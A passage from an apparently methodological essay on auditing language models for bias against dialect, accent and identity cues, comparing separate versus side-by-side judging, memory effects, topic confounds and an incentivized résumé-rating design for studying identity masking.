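where each difference is the score of the standard English version minus the score of the AAE version. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. With separate ratings, most effects were small to moderate. When the tweets were side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by 52% on average and were large for 11 of the 12 traits. Telling DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini which tweet was in AAE increased the side-by-side gaps further. Some other versions of Llama didn't consistently show more bias side by side.

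Positive and negative differences cancel out in d, so the team also averaged the absolute differences. That average is above zero even if scores vary only by chance, so it needs to be compared with the average absolute difference between two ratings of the same tweet.

A side-by-side comparison may exaggerate bias because it draws attention to the only thing that differs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that length and tone sway both human and model judges more when they compare two answers than when they score one. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) audited speech models using speakers with six different accents. When a model judge scored 2,880 answers separately, accent had no significant effect. But in pairwise comparisons, answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent lost 192 times and won 142. When the judge picked the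 best and worst of several answers, the difference disappeared.

The right format depends on what the system does. For a chatbot that answers one person's question, scoring each response separately is the better way to measure the unmasked gap. Auditors should use side-by-side comparisons for a tool that ranks job applicants, since the tool itself compares people. They should allow ties and run each pair in both orders to avoid the false alarms of the Sydney résumé test.

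### Products with memory

An audit that sends a single message to a model with no chat history can overstate how much masking helps in a product with memory. Auditors should therefore send the masked version from both a new account and one whose earlier chats reveal the user's identity. If masking gains 10 points on the new account but only 2 on the other, it does little for long-term users.

Real conversations make better test histories than invented ones, but their topics can mislead auditors. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) extended Kearney's test on real conversations to a second dataset and three other models. Where the models' salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between groups averaged about $360, while recommendations for individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. Conversation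 topics predicted the models' answers much better than users' demographics did.

If one group's test accounts contain more chats about job searches, the audit could mistake an effect of topic for an effect of identity. Giving every group the same topics solves this. But groups may use chatbots for different things, and matching the topics would then remove part of the difference that users experience. Auditors could run the test with and without matched topics and report both results.

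### Rating invented applicants for a real reward

Researchers can send invented questions to a chatbot without deceiving anyone, but invented job applications waste employers' time and can make them suspicious of real applicants with similar résumés. This difference matters for studying masking because many applicants are trying to get past both an AI tool and a human recruiter.

Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) developed an alternative in *Incentivized Resume Rating*. Employers recruiting students at the University of Pennsylvania each rated 40 résumés they knew were hypothetical. In return, they each received the résumés of 10 real students who matched the preferences their ratings revealed. This gave employers a reason to rate carefully, because careless ratings would bring them unsuitable candidates.

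The method also gives more information than a callback. An employer may not call a strong applicant who seems likely to turn the job down, so a callback reflects both the employer's interest and a guess about whether the applicant would accept. Kessler and colleagues asked employers to rate the two separately, each on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, employers were no more or less interested in women and minority candidates, but they thought white women were less likely than white men to accept an offer. Kessler and colleagues also found some evidence that employers hiring for science and engineering discriminated against white women and minority men.

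To study masking, researchers could include whitened and unwhitened versions of the hypothetical résumés and show some recruiters an AI tool's ranking. They could then use the ratings to estimate how much whitening helps with the AI tool, with the recruiter, and with both together.

The method measures ratings rather than hiring decisions, and recruiters who know that a résumé is hypothetical may hide a prejudice they would act on in private. The reward doesn't fully solve this problem, because the researchers ignored preferences about race and gender when they chose the real students. The résumés also have to suit the job. When the team repeated the study at the University of Pittsburgh, employers immediately rejected many of the résumés because the candidates had the wrong major, and the results were too weak to be useful.

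### Collecting identity data

The writing task and the panel depend on knowing participants' race, religion or sexuality, which some would rather hide. Researchers should ask participants to report their own identity and let them skip the question, because inferring identity from names or dialect would misclassify many people and miss those who mask successfully. Researchers can store the answers separately from the messages and publish only results for large groups.

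The most direct way to observe masking is to record what people type and then delete, but this text is especially sensitive because they decided not to share it. Software on the participant's own device could analyse the draft and report only whether the person had removed a cue to their identity. Even then, people who know that software is checking their drafts may write differently.

People who most fear exposure may refuse to take part. Suppose researchers invite 100 people, 70 join, and 14 of those mask. The masking rate among participants is 20%, but the rate for all 100 could be from 14% to 44%, depending on how many of the 30 who refused would have masked.
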